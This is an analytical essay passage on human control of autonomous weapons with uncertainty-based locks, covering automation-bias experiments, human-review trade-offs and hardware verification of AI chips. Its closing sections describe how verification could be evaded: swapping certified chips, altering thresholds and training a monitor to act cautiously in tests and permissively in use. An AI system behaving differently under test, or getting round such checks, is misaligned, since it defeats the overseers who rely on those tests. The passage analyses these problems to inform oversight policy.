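Many advocates of "meaningful human control" want a person, rather than a circuit, to be the last safeguard. Their main reason is that people and neural networks make different mistakes. An image classifier may label a school bus as an ostrich, which a person would never do, and an engineered fail-safe may miss the error too. A person can also answer for the decision in court. On stricter versions of this view, a person should normally choose the target, and the power to veto would be enough only in special cases, such as a system that shoots down incoming missiles.

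People also make terrible mistakes. In 1994, US fighter pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. Cummings notes that one investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller in touch with the fighters did not know this.

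A more specific worry is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five untimed practice rounds, they completed ten main rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft were hidden. After most of their answers, an adviser suggested an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or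 still in testing.

Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, 25 percent among those with a moderate amount and 16 percent among those with the most. The researchers conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Participants also changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, which are more like the uncertain cases that a lock would hand over to a person.

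These results are less alarming than they may sound. Changing an answer is a mistake only if the first answer was right, and the main measure did not distinguish between right and wrong first answers. Participants also got only 53 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they looked at errors, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice.

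| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds right | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all rounds counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, predicted share of rounds with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, share of all rounds counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Cadets were about half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice, even after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Cadets also changed 8.5 percent of their answers when the adviser had been extensively tested, but 4.6 percent when it was still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. This is encouraging for a lock that warns users when it hands them a decision, because trained users may take the warning seriously.

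The 45 percent figure is much harder to interpret. If half of the advice was right, the figure would mean that people ignored about nine in ten correct recommendations. The count may include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer, leaving nothing to change. The researchers also caution that keeping an answer can reflect confidence in it rather than distrust of the AI.

The cadets were volunteers who earned a small course bonus, and they were not under fire. The public had also taken the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The most important limitation for locks is that the experiment measured only errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice. It could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alarm. A lock that stays open gives no alarm, and an operator may take that as a sign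 that the target has been checked. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate, so a more accurate lock could make its supervisors less watchful.

### What a person can add

The effect of a human check depends on which shots the person sees. The weapon in the earlier example makes 1,000 right and 100 wrong decisions to fire, and a lock at the medium threshold stops 100 of the right shots and 70 of the wrong ones. Suppose a person judges each shot correctly either 90 or 60 percent of the time, and that the person's mistakes are independent of the lock's.

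| Arrangement | Shots the person reviews | Wrong / right attacks if the person is 90% accurate | Wrong / right attacks if the person is 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock alone | 0 | 30 / 900 | 30 / 900 |
| Lock, and a person can release blocked shots | 170 | 37 / 990 | 58 / 960 |
| Person must approve every shot, no lock | 1,100 | 10 / 900 | 40 / 600 |
| Lock and person must both permit fire | 930 | 3 / 810 | 12 / 540 |

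A person whose only power is to release the lock can only add attacks. Many of these will be correct engagements that the lock had blocked, which is useful to an army, but some will be wrong. The 30 confident errors never reach the person because they do not trip the lock, yet a different kind of judgement would be most valuable for those errors. If the human is meant to act as a fail-safe, they should therefore have to approve the shots that the lock permits as well as those it blocks.

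Having a person approve every shot takes many more reviews, and tired or hurried people are less accurate. If their accuracy falls to 60 percent, they do worse than the lock alone on both counts. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that someone who has to approve a thousand targets in a day is only rubber-stamping them. Over 24 hours without a break, that is 86 seconds per target. If the lock sent the person only the doubtful 15 percent or so, they would have more than nine minutes for each, but they would again not see the errors the weapon made with high confidence.

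The same organisation cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly dismissed a warning of a US missile attack. Petrov knew the warning system was new and untested, and he had one alarm to consider and enough time to doubt it. The organisation asks what he would have done with dozens of simultaneous high-confidence alerts. He also succeeded because he had information the system lacked. Such information is the main thing a person can contribute when a lock trips. For example, a soldier may know that a friendly patrol is on the road or that a village is holding a harvest festival.

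ARI wants the law to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous attack. It argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a basic picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. The evidence includes a laboratory study of drivers watching traffic rather than people looking for camouflaged vehicles, so these times may well be too short for a targeting decision. ARI calls five seconds a deliberately conservative minimum and accepts that time alone does not guarantee real oversight.

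Even if a person takes only five seconds to decide, a munition diving at 50 metres per second covers 250 metres in that time. If it needs another 100 metres to turn away safely, the lock has to hand over the decision at least 350 metres from the target, where the image is smaller and less clear than it will be later. A munition that can circle should do so while the person decides. If it cannot, or if no answer arrives in time, it should not attack. An interceptor may have less than five seconds, in which case a handover makes a person responsible for a decision they have no real chance to make.

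### Could rivals check each other's locks?

An army may hesitate to accept false trips if it suspects that its enemy's weapons have no locks. In principle, a treaty could require both sides to fit locks, but each side would need a way to check the other's weapons without learning how to defeat them.

The nearest proposal comes from work on AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a second processor that sits beside an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. This "guarantee processor" could sign statements about what the chip is running, so that others could verify them without seeing the underlying data. It could also enforce rules. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could even destroy the chip. The paper is mainly about data centres, but it suggests, as a more speculative use,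 that such devices in drones could verify what behavioural limits the drones' software contains. A lock could use one to certify that it has a particular monitor and a threshold no higher than 0.01.

Nobody has shown that this would work in a weapon. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but say that several technical problems remain and that early versions may have to compromise on security. They also say it would be very difficult to prevent an army from swapping out the chip when a conflict begins. A lock has a similar but simpler weakness, because an army could keep the certified chip and run a wire around the barrier.

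Changing the threshold would be easier still. The proposed design could let anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states update the rules. If the owner has that power, it can change the threshold as soon as a war starts, even if inspectors verified it in peacetime. If a rival has to agree, no army will accept the arrangement, because the rival could block an urgent change. The proposal also includes an option to make chips stop working unless they receive regular updates, perhaps every three months. This could keep the locks on a munition current, but an army would fear being disarmed by someone withholding an update.

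Even if an army reports its threshold truthfully, rivals learn little from it unless they know how good the monitor is. A limit of 0.01 on a poorly calibrated monitor may allow more wrong attacks than a limit of 0.05 on a good one. To compare locks, rivals would have to test each other's monitors, and the results would reveal which decoys work. The guarantee processor might run such tests and disclose only the score. But an army could train a monitor to be cautious in tests and permissive in use, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that designing tests that withstand deliberate underperformance is still an open problem.

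Armies could make a cruder check by examining captured weapons, as Ukrainian investigators did with computers from Russian drones. An army that recovered an unexploded munition could see whether it contained a physical barrier, which is harder to hide than a line of code. But it could not easily tell what uncertainty threshold the weapon had used, and it could inspect the weapon only after the enemy had begun to fire.
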